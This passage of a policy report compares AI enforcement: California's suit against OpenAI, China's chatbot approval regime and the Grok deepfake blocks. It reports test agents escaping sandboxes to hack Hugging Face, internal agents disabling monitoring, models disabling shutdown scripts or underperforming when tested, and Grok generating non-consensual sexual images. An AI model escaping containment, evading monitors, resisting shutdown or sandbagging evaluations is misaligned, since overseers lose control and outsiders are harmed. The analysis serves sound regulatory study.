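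The unfairness claim would be harder to decide. A judge would have to weigh the danger of testing models with their safeguards off against the value of finding out what they can do. OpenAI can fairly say that somebody has to run such tests. The state would answer that OpenAI could have run them in a more secure environment and watched them properly.

If the state wins, the court can order OpenAI to stop the practice and return money it obtained improperly. California also wants the company to give up any profits from the violations. The civil penalty is up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the state has sued both the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and the company it controls.

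How much OpenAI would pay depends on what the court counts. If it counted 80 losses of control against both defendants, the maximum would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

But if the court counted each time a misleading promise reached a customer, a million customers would bring the maximum penalty for a single defendant to $2.5 billion. Courts have counted violations in roughly this way before. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading marketing of its pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each violation of this law and a related one on false advertising. An appeals court later cut this to $302 million.

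### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the right to clean air or a passable road. It must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. California also has to show that OpenAI caused the danger.

The usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the hazard or pay for its removal. Its purpose is to end a danger, not to compensate people for past harm. Here, the order might require OpenAI to isolate its test environments from the internet, monitor every test of a model that can hack, and let an independent expert check both.

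OpenAI has two obvious objections. One is that an attack on a single company does not interfere with a right that everyone shares. The state has tried to answer this by arguing that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet. The Medicare breach helps the state's case, since the victim was a public body with no connection to AI development.

OpenAI can also argue that the danger is over. Since the attack, it has restricted internet access and required monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning runs that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. But in October, after announcing these measures, OpenAI reported that some agents it used internally had disabled monitoring. Bonta cites this in the lawsuit, and it is good evidence that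 the danger has continued.

Some judges are wary of stretching nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, because it thought nuisance law should not cover the sale of a legal product. California has a better argument against OpenAI than Oklahoma had. OpenAI's own agents, running on computers it controlled, attacked outsiders who had bought nothing from it, which is more like a factory's smoke drifting over a town than a shop selling a dangerous product.

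Other states have used similar laws against OpenAI's products. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a June lawsuit whose claims include deceptive practices, public nuisance and negligence. Florida's complaint concerns what ChatGPT told its users, while California's concerns models that customers had mostly never used.

### Why the state used general law

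SB 53 gave California few grounds for acting against OpenAI. Because nobody was hurt, OpenAI's silence about an escaped agent would usually be legal under the act. The act also prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, but it defines that risk so narrowly that OpenAI's assurances about its sandboxes might not qualify. General law has no such definitions and no compute threshold.

Criminal law also fits the case poorly, because laws against hacking mostly punish people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and nobody has suggested that an OpenAI employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The 2025 restructuring agreement binds only OpenAI, so other developers would learn little about their own duties from a case based on it.

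California has combined general and specific laws in other cases. In *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, California Attorney General Bonta and San Francisco's city attorney used both the Unfair Competition Law and statutes written for the problem to sue a group that distributed computer code for 3D-printed guns. In the OpenAI case, the state has to persuade a judge that the general law covers careless testing, because no statute says so.

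General laws may also last longer than AI-specific ones. Congress has several times considered overriding state AI laws, but the ban that the House passed in 2025 exempted laws that treat AI like anything else. A federal law that overrode SB 53 might therefore not affect this lawsuit.

### Rules that begin at release

Many AI rules apply when a developer puts a model on sale. The reports that SB 53 and the EU Code require for each new model are normally due by then. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released, so neither report would have come due. The EU is still asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped models, but the AI Act may exempt such testing. OpenAI's own framework had a similar gap, because it required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical.

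Rules about release can add to the danger. They encourage developers to test what a model can do before selling it, and a good test of hacking ability needs a model that doesn't refuse to hack. If the rules don't also specify how to contain the test, a careful developer may run dangerous experiments that a careless one would skip.

The biologists of the 1970s addressed this problem with rules that applied to the experiment and required stricter precautions as the hazard grew. Similar rules for AI could let developers test weak models in an ordinary sandbox but require machines with no physical connection to the internet for models that can find unknown software flaws. Inspectors could not watch billions of runs, but they could check how a company had set up its machines, much as a biosafety committee checks a laboratory.

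This matters more if companies stop releasing their best models. The California Attorney General alleges that the models OpenAI is developing are far more advanced than any on the market. The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees, who see a meaningful risk that rapid progress will very soon lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

Outsiders can't check how advanced the unreleased models are. But if the state is right, rules that begin at release apply least to the models that most need regulation. A company that decided a model was too dangerous to sell would avoid most of the paperwork and could still use the model every day to write software and do research. Stricter release rules would give companies more reason to keep models internal. That doesn't make the models safe, since the one that did most of the damage to Hugging Face had no customers.

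SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the companies write these summaries themselves, and OpenAI did not understand what its agents were doing in June.

### Lawsuits as enforcement

Bonta could sue without waiting for the legislature to pass a new law, and no legislature would have thought to ban the particular things these agents did. A lawsuit also gives the state better ways to find out what happened, because each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a company that refuses.

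A court order would also be harder to avoid than a company policy. OpenAI can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes, but it would need a judge's permission to change an injunction. A judge might order the company to keep the promises it made in August. Violating an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law can cost up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A judge can also hold the company in contempt.

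The main weakness of lawsuits is that they are slow. In 2000 Santa Clara County sued paint companies over lead paint in old houses, and other Californian cities and counties joined in. The judge found a public nuisance and ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. OpenAI would probably have replaced the models involved many times over before a court reached a full judgment. A court can act faster by granting a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the trial, but the state would first have to show that it was likely to win or that waiting would do serious harm.

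Lawsuits also leave other developers unsure what the law requires. Anthropic and Meta have reported escapes of their own, but an order against OpenAI would not bind them, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other judges. A settlement would clarify the law even less. A developer that wants to behave well needs to know in advance how secure a sandbox must be, and a judge with no technical training is not the best person to decide that.

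Finally, the state depends on facts that the company controls. Bonta has to rely on voluntary disclosure, his subpoenas and whatever the court can make OpenAI hand over. Hugging Face happened to catch the attackers, but Australia learned of its breach only because OpenAI looked for it and sent an email. Much of the evidence in California's complaint also comes from OpenAI's own reports, so its rivals may conclude that it is safer to publish less or not to search old records. Aviation regulators reduce this problem by offering some protection to people who promptly report their own mistakes. A law that required developers to report every escape, and punished concealment more heavily than the escape itself, would do something similar.

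Victims are unlikely to enforce the law through their own lawsuits. Hugging Face has the clearest reason to sue, but its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. The two companies work in the same small industry, and OpenAI has since given Hugging Face special access to its cybersecurity models. Hugging Face's customers would struggle to use the same laws as the state. A private person can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only after losing money or property, and over a public nuisance only after suffering a special injury that the general public did not. A customer whose dataset an agent only copied might meet neither condition.

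## China: the state writes the rules and checks models before release

A chatbot must pass a government review before a Chinese company can offer it to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the review and can reject a chatbot. By contrast, California's Attorney General can only go to court after a developer has broken the law.

### Who writes the rules

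CAC is both a government agency and the office of a Communist Party commission. It and six other national bodies issued the central rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) classes them as binding, but they are regulations, not a statute. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an AI statute has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023. In November 2026 officials promised to speed up work on it, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), but China still had no national law devoted to AI.

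The regulator softened its draft rules after companies and academics objected. The April 2023 draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was accurate, and fined them up to 100,000 yuan for some breaches. The final version dropped that fine and required only "effective measures" to improve the data. It also exempted research and tools that a company does not offer to the public.

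A standards body, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), turns these general duties into tests. Research institutes and technology companies help draft its documents, with CAC closely involved. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee wrote its latest framework on AI risks "under the guidance" of CAC, with help from companies, institutes and CAC's own data and technology centre. Companies also contributed expertise to the EU's Code of Practice, but the Chinese process has no independent chairs between them and the regulator.

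### How a service gets approval

In practice, the procedure works more like a licence than a notification, although its Chinese name, *bei'an*, means filing a record. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* gives the rules in English. They apply to services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise society, a description that officials can interpret broadly enough to cover almost any public chatbot.

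The provider first carries out a safety assessment, or hires someone to do it. It then sends the results to the CAC office in its province, along with its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Local officials check the documents and test the model with their own questions. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the CAC's national office for a second review.

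A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model only has to register the app with the local office. Either way, the company must display the model's name and filing or registration number where users can see them.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and another 955 apps and functions had registered, according to CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 filings by the end of 2025, 446 of them from that year, so CAC approved more services in the first ten months of 2026 (497) than in all of 2025. Foreign companies have to file too. Apple completed a filing in November to bring its Apple Intelligence features to tablets and laptops in China, according to a headline on Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

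### What the test measures

The safety assessment follows national standard GB/T 45654-2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so companies may in theory ignore it. But *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) finds that it is the de facto benchmark for getting a large model approved, so companies that want approval have little choice but to follow it.

The standard grew out of a TC260 document of February 2024, which set these minimum samples and pass marks:

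| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything. The test's questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model that refuses every political question will fail.

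The 31 risks fall into five groups. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state or divide the country. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy in services that need to be especially reliable, such as medical advice. The provider writes its own question bank, which must have at least 2,000 questions.

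These pass marks make sense for a censor who wants to keep most bad content away from most people. They make much less sense for a danger where one failure is enough. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for help with a weapon, and that each rewording of the request has an independent 5% chance of getting through. The chance that someone succeeds at least once in 20 attempts is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

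None of the 31 risks concerns whether a model can break into a power company or hide its abilities from testers. The 2024 document did tell developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in making biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of this.

### Services taken down and companies punished

CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2026, with unfiled models and missing labels among its first targets. Xinhua reported that by early July officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. They had also removed nine open-source datasets. The second phase targeted fake news, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to children. By September, officials had dealt with about 2,400 more websites and apps and 49,000 user accounts in this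 phase, according to Xinhua.

The 14,000 products outnumber the 2,200 services and apps on the two official lists by more than six to one. The figures are not directly comparable, because some of the products may have had approval but broken another rule. Still, a great many products evidently reached the public before any official had looked at them.

Since September 2025, China has required providers to put a visible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that China regulates AI output more completely than any other country or bloc in its comparison.

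Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) lists ten recent punishments, two of which show what usually happens. A company in Sichuan ran a chat and image generator inside the messaging app WeChat, with neither kind of label and without the required safety assessment. Regulators ordered the generator offline. A company in Jiangsu resold access to several large models through two websites, also without an assessment, and got a warning and an order to correct the fault.

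Xinhua doesn't name either company, and neither seems to have been a model developer of significant size. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that CAC also sanctioned Jianying and Jimeng AI, two popular video tools from TikTok's owner ByteDance, over labels. If the report is right, large companies are not exempt.

The Interim Measures allow warnings, public criticism and, if a provider refuses to correct a serious fault, suspension of the service, but they leave fines to other laws. The main one is the Cybersecurity Law, whose revised version took effect in January 2026. *人工智能月刊* (2026), from the law firm Merits and Tree, describes this as laying a foundation for governing AI. The revision raised the top fine for the most serious failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. It also added an article on AI, quoted in *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which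 directs the state to strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment" but doesn't tell developers what to do.

A $1.4 million fine would not deter the imaginary developer that stood to gain $40 million by skipping its tests, but losing permission to operate would, because the gain comes from the release. CAC has shown it will do this to a large company. In July 2021 it ordered app stores to remove Didi, China's biggest ride-hailing service, days after the company listed its shares in New York. A year later it fined Didi 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, mostly under data protection laws that allow much larger penalties than the rules on AI.

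Individuals can also go to prison. In January 2026 an appeals court heard what Merits and Tree calls China's first case of an AI service provider sentenced over pornography.

### A system designed around content

China built its AI rules on top of its system for controlling the internet. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) say the series began in March 2022 with rules on the algorithms that choose what people see in news feeds and short-video apps. Rules on synthetic voices and faces followed in January 2023, and rules on services that imitate human companions in 2026.

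Both the early rules and the Interim Measures are triggered when a service could influence public opinion, whereas the EU and California use training compute as the trigger. A modest chatbot with a large audience therefore needs approval in China, but a far more powerful model that a company uses only internally doesn't.

The examples that officials publicise fit this history. The September list from the campaign's second phase began with people who had used AI to rewrite classic novels such as *Journey to the West*, giving the heroes new personalities to attract viewers. It also included fake disaster footage and disturbing cartoons aimed at children. Some of this does harm, and other governments worry about it too, but none of it has much to do with the dangers that OpenAI calls Critical.

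### Loss of control enters official documents

Chinese officials have nonetheless been writing about those dangers for two years. TC260's first AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 revision added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports. The revision also made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle.

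The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September 2026 and is much more concrete. It no longer treats loss of control as a distant risk. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to carry on with a task, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of isolation and entered real systems to improve their scores. The last case closely matches OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The framework also warns that AI has begun to improve itself in ways that might exceed people's ability to predict or control it.

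This account is franker than those in some Western laws. SB 53, for instance, defines a loss of control as reportable only if it causes death or injury. But the framework is a guideline, so a developer that ignored it would break no rule unless a binding document required the same thing. It advises developers on how to build and run models, calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks, and describes innovation as the "first priority".

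The CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper actions, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. *Boiling the Frog* reports that TC260 is also working on a mandatory standard for agents. Companies would be legally required to follow it, which would make it a bigger change than any of the frameworks.

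In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers and support research on the risks of advanced systems. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, similar to the thresholds that American developers use. No regulator enforces the commitments or the framework.

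AI safety has become a respectable subject in China. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control, and Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry now finds it harder to treat safety as a side issue. In an earlier column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Thorbecke noted that Chinese researchers had also acknowledged the risks. However, statements by officials and founders are weak evidence of what happens in laboratories. DeepSeek, for example, signed the industry commitments but still failed the AI Safety Index.

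### Before release and inside the company

If a Chinese developer trained a model like the ones that attacked Hugging Face but never meant to sell it, the Interim Measures would not apply, because they exempt research and internal use. The developer would not have to tell CAC about the model or have it tested. The EU's and California's rules have a similar gap, but California's is narrower than China's because SB 53 requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use.

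Some other rules apply earlier. Since December 2023, research projects in certain sensitive areas of AI have needed approval from an ethics committee, usually the institution's own, followed by a second review by outside experts. The areas include systems that can sway public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting safety or health. This could catch some dangerous projects, but only if the institution is honest about what it is doing. He Jiankui got around an ethics review by forging the approval.

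Hacking laws and incident-reporting rules would also apply if an AI agent broke into a computer system. Since November 2025, network operators in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, compared with 15 days in California. This duty falls mainly on whoever runs the affected system, so the victim might have to report an attack before the developer knew its agent was responsible.

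Officials intend to close the gap. At the press conference where they promised a faster AI law, they also described safety standards that would cover AI from development to deployment. They gave no timetable, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026).

### Weights that anyone can download

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run a copy. But CAC approves services, so it reviews the chatbot that Chinese users see, together with its keyword filters and moderators. Someone abroad who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters or moderators.

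Developers also train some restrictions into the model, but other people can train them out. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. If outsiders can remove the restrictions that matter most to the state, they can probably also remove those on hacking or weapons. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models has exposed the limits of safeguards that the developer controls.

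Framework 3.0 acknowledges that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that a developer cannot repair every copy. But it also criticises closed models, because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly audit them. This criticism suits China, whose developers mostly publish their weights while their American rivals mostly don't, but it is still fair. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, it used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, after more restricted American models had proved less helpful.

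In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. British testers found this, but the Chinese standard would not have required anyone to look for it before release.

China may restrict what its developers send abroad. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes an October proposal to add 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. The draft distinguishes between transferring a technology and giving customers access to a service. Publishing weights looks more like a transfer, so the final wording could matter a great deal to companies such as Moonshot. Governments usually use export controls to keep an advantage at home, but these controls could also give the Chinese government a say before a dangerous model's weights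 became public.

### The strengths and limits of approval before release

China's filing system is the closest thing yet to the licence for wide release that Anderljung and colleagues considered. A company must satisfy officials before it can earn money from the public, whereas an authority that has to sue or fine a developer acts while the product is already making money.

Approval also makes it easy to spot a company that launches without filing, because every legal service has a number that anyone can look up. Huawei now checks for the number before listing an AI app in its store. In Becker's formula, the chance of punishment is therefore high for a well-known company that doesn't file, whatever the size of the fine. The chance is much lower for a company that files but skimps on its tests, because the number only shows that officials accepted the paperwork and the answers they saw.

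*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that the existing duties to assess and monitor models could be extended to more severe threats. This is legally plausible, because CAC would need only a new standard, not new powers, to add a hacking test to the filing. Designing the test would be harder. An official can decide in seconds whether an answer about Tiananmen Square is acceptable, but METR's review of Anthropic found no such clear test for a dangerous model. Models may also hide their abilities from evaluators, as Framework 3.0 itself warns, and this would be easy to do if the test were a list of questions with a pass mark.

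Outsiders can't tell how well the system works now. CAC names the services that pass but not those that fail, and it doesn't publish its reasons. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed at first for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers what to change and passed on the second attempt, after a months-long process. In theory it could have challenged a refusal in court, but companies have good reason not to sue a regulator whose approval they will need for their next product.

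Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether CAC has ever held back a model over the kinds of danger that concern frontier safety researchers. No such case is on the public record. What is known about the test suggests that a model is more likely to fail for politically unacceptable answers about the Communist Party than for advanced hacking ability.

The state's aims could also make it less willing to refuse a release. The government wants Chinese companies to catch up with American ones, and the officials who can refuse a release answer to leaders who have made AI a national priority. This gives the government a conflict of interest, as it would a private developer. In California, a watchdog group can at least accuse the company in public and ask the Attorney General to act. A Chinese group that accused CAC of approving a dangerous model would have no independent regulator to turn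 to, and CAC also decides what may appear on the Chinese internet.

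## Grok: what happens when countries block a product

China checks chatbots before the public can use them, but most other governments act only once a product is in use, when their fastest option is to block it. In January 2026 Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to digitally undress real women and children in photographs. Malaysia followed a day later. Britain, California and the EU opened legal cases instead, which have moved much more slowly.

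### Three million images in eleven days

xAI had built Grok into X, the social network that Musk also controls. In late December 2025 X let users edit any picture on the network by asking Grok in a public reply. Someone could respond to a stranger's holiday photo by asking for her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture underneath.

The best available count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers classified a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted in 11 days, then scaled up the result. Eunews (2026) reports the total as 3 million sexually explicit images. About 23,000 appeared to show children, and *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all of these as child sexual abuse material. The group's own categories were looser and counted people in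 swimwear as sexualised. It also did not look at the prompts, so its figures don't show how many images were illegal or made without consent. The New York Times used a stricter measure and still estimated 1.8 million in nine days.

X first warned its users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X left Grok unchanged for several more days.

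| Date (2026) | What authorities did | What X did |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 January | Malaysia sent a first notice; Britain's regulator Ofcom demanded an explanation | Warned users |
| 9 January | Ofcom's deadline expired | Limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened an investigation | |
| 14 January | California opened an investigation | Stopped Grok's account from undressing real people |
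| 16 January | California demanded that xAI stop | |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifted its block | |
| 26 January | The European Commission opened a case | |
| 1 February | Indonesia lifted its block | |

Under the restrictions of 14 January, Grok's account on X would no longer make pictures that put real people in revealing clothes for any user. X also blocked other ways of making such pictures on the network, but only where they are illegal. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) also reports this geographic limit.

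Neither part fully worked. In mid-January, Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another and got sexualised versions in 45 of 55 attempts. At the end of the month, they got them in 29 of 43. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) notes that Grok produced such images even when users told it that the people had not consented. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

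### What each authority could do

Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok under a 2020 regulation that forbids online services to carry prohibited content and lets the ministry block those that do. The ministry did not need a court order. Malaysia's regulator blocked Grok under the Communications and Multimedia Act of 1998. It had already sent X and xAI two notices asking for better safeguards, and the companies had replied mainly by pointing to their system for user complaints. Malaysia restored access after X said it had added protections. Indonesia restored access after X described its new measures in a letter, but the ministry warned that it would block Grok again if the abuse returned.

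Ofcom is investigating X under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) puts the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested Grok through accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, so they didn't depend on X for access. By mid-October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had still not issued the provisional notice that must come before any fine. It narrowed the investigation to illegal content to move faster.

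On 3 February, Ofcom decided that xAI, the company that made Grok, was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, offers search or produces pornography (Digital Watch, *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). Ofcom can therefore investigate X over a picture that Grok posted publicly, but may have no power over the same picture made privately in Grok's separate app.

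The European Commission's case rests on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. X also had to assess Grok's features before adding them if they could seriously change those risks, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). Vergnolle found no mention of Grok in X's three annual risk reports, one of which rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". This looks like strong evidence for the Commission, but the case was still undecided in early December. The Commission can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

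The Commission earlier fined X €120 million for matters unrelated to Grok, including the blue checkmarks X sells to users, which the Commission considered deceptive. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X is challenging the fine in court and that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X. Any fine over Grok would probably face the same opposition.

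California Attorney General Bonta wrote to xAI two days after opening his investigation. He demanded that it immediately stop creating and distributing the images and gave it five days to show what steps it had taken. He cited state laws against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images, along with the Unfair Competition Law, which he later used against OpenAI. Such a letter carries no penalty, so he would have to go to court to get a fine or a binding order.

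### Which pressure worked

X announced its main restrictions four days after the first block, two days after Ofcom opened its case and the same day California opened its own. By then, three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, and the British government was threatening new laws. Because all this happened within a week, nobody outside the company can say which of these events led to the decision.

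California's demand letter and the Commission's formal case both came after the restrictions, so neither can have caused them, although X may have expected both. The Commission had ordered X on 8 January to keep its documents about Grok.

The evidence about the two blocks is slightly better. X gave both governments assurances, and both cited X's new safeguards when they restored access. But X had announced most of those safeguards on 14 January, before either block ended, so the blocks may have achieved little beyond what X was already doing.

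X's decision to block some pictures only where they are illegal suggests it was more concerned with legal liability than with the harm, which is the same everywhere. The law also seems to have mattered to investors. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million as it prepared to go public. No regulator had fined it over the images by then.

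The pressure worked best on Grok's public replies, which changed within two weeks, while the private chatbot went on producing similar pictures for the Reuters reporters. The clearest example of cause and effect in Ofcom's investigation concerned a different problem. Ofcom found that some accounts could view pornography on X without proof of age and told the company, which fixed the fault immediately. In that case, a single regulator had identified a specific fault that cost X little to fix.

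### How a block is carried out

When someone opens Grok's website, their phone first requests the site's numerical address from a server, usually one run by their internet provider. A government can order providers to return no address or to send the user to a warning page. It can also order them to block all traffic to the real address, but this may cut off unrelated sites that share that address.

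Encryption hides what users do on a site, so the provider can't tell a request to undress a classmate from a request for help with homework and has to block the whole site or none of it. People can get around the simplest blocks by changing a setting or using a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country. Grok's account on X, which neither government had blocked, told one user that Malaysia's block was easy to bypass.

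Blocking a product takes a tool away from people who did nothing wrong and may rely on it, though this harm is hard to measure. Two economists, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, studied programmers in Italy when ChatGPT became unavailable there in 2023. They first found that the programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. In their later, larger study, less experienced programmers briefly did better without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks.

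The cost of a block depends on how much the developer sells in the country. If a country supplies 1% of the sales of a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a two-week block costs the company about $8 million. That loss would matter little to the imaginary developer that gained $40 million by skipping its tests. A block by the EU or the United States would cost far more, and so would one that dozens of smaller countries copied.

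Even a complete block would not stop development. xAI trains its models in and around Memphis, Tennessee, where Indonesian officials have no authority. It could keep building the next version of Grok during the three weeks that Indonesia blocked the current one. The AI Office's power to have a model withdrawn has the same limit, because it covers only the European market. Blocking is therefore a reasonable response to a product that harms people through its use, such as an image editor, but a poor response to a model that might escape from its developer during a test.

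Britain's procedure is slower because Ofcom must persuade a court. The court can order internet providers to block a site, or payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with it. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee, explains why this power is hard to use. Ofcom can apply only while the breach continues, so a site can avoid an order by temporarily blocking British visitors. Even a temporary order needs nearly as much evidence as a permanent one. Griffiths suggests letting courts act on reasonable suspicion in urgent cases and extend orders to copies of a blocked site.

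Italy has twice tried to block a chatbot under data protection law, with different results. In March 2023 its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. OpenAI had a reason to negotiate because it wanted to keep its European customers. It restored access after four weeks, once it had explained its use of data more clearly, given people a way to object and started asking users to confirm their age. In January 2025 the regulator made a similar order against DeepSeek, which had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but many people could still open the website, and anyone could download the model's weights.

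### The free-speech objection

Musk complained that Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. Ofcom responds that it enforces only British law, and that platforms can protect people in Britain without removing anything for users elsewhere. When Washington attacked the Commission's earlier fine, the Commission's spokesman similarly said the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens.

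These replies are convincing for the images themselves. Sexual pictures of children are illegal almost everywhere, and a fake nude of a private person adds little to public debate. The Commission and Ofcom also give a company a chance to respond before they punish it.

The objection has more force against blocking, because a block removes much lawful speech along with the abuse. Who decides also matters. In 2022 Indonesia used the same regulation to block PayPal, Yahoo and the game store Steam because they had failed to register with the government. Some people could not access their money until officials reopened PayPal for a few days. A ministry that can block a service without going to court can protect victims within days, but it can also make mistakes just as quickly or use the power against its critics. British courts may order a block only if it is proportionate and needed to prevent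 significant harm. That protects users better, but Ofcom has not yet asked for one.

A developer can act more precisely than any internet provider by switching off only the feature that causes the harm, as X eventually did for Grok's public account. A government that wants a proportionate result can therefore set a short deadline for changing the feature and block the product only if that fails, as Malaysia did with its two notices.

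### From Grok to a European ban

The European Commission did not want a new law at first. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reports that Commissioner Virkkunen thought existing laws such as the Digital Services Act were sufficient. Members of the European Parliament disagreed and announced in mid-January that they would seek a ban on "nudifier" apps.

They could add the ban to an existing bill. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the AI Act. Spain proposed adding the ban in the Council, where national governments negotiate, and two parliamentary committees backed a version in March by 101 votes to 9. The Council and Parliament reached a deal on 7 May, and the law took effect in July, with the ban starting on 2 December. That is quick for the EU, but *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from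 the digital rights group EDRi, points out that the same law delayed important safeguards for high-risk AI until December 2027 or later.

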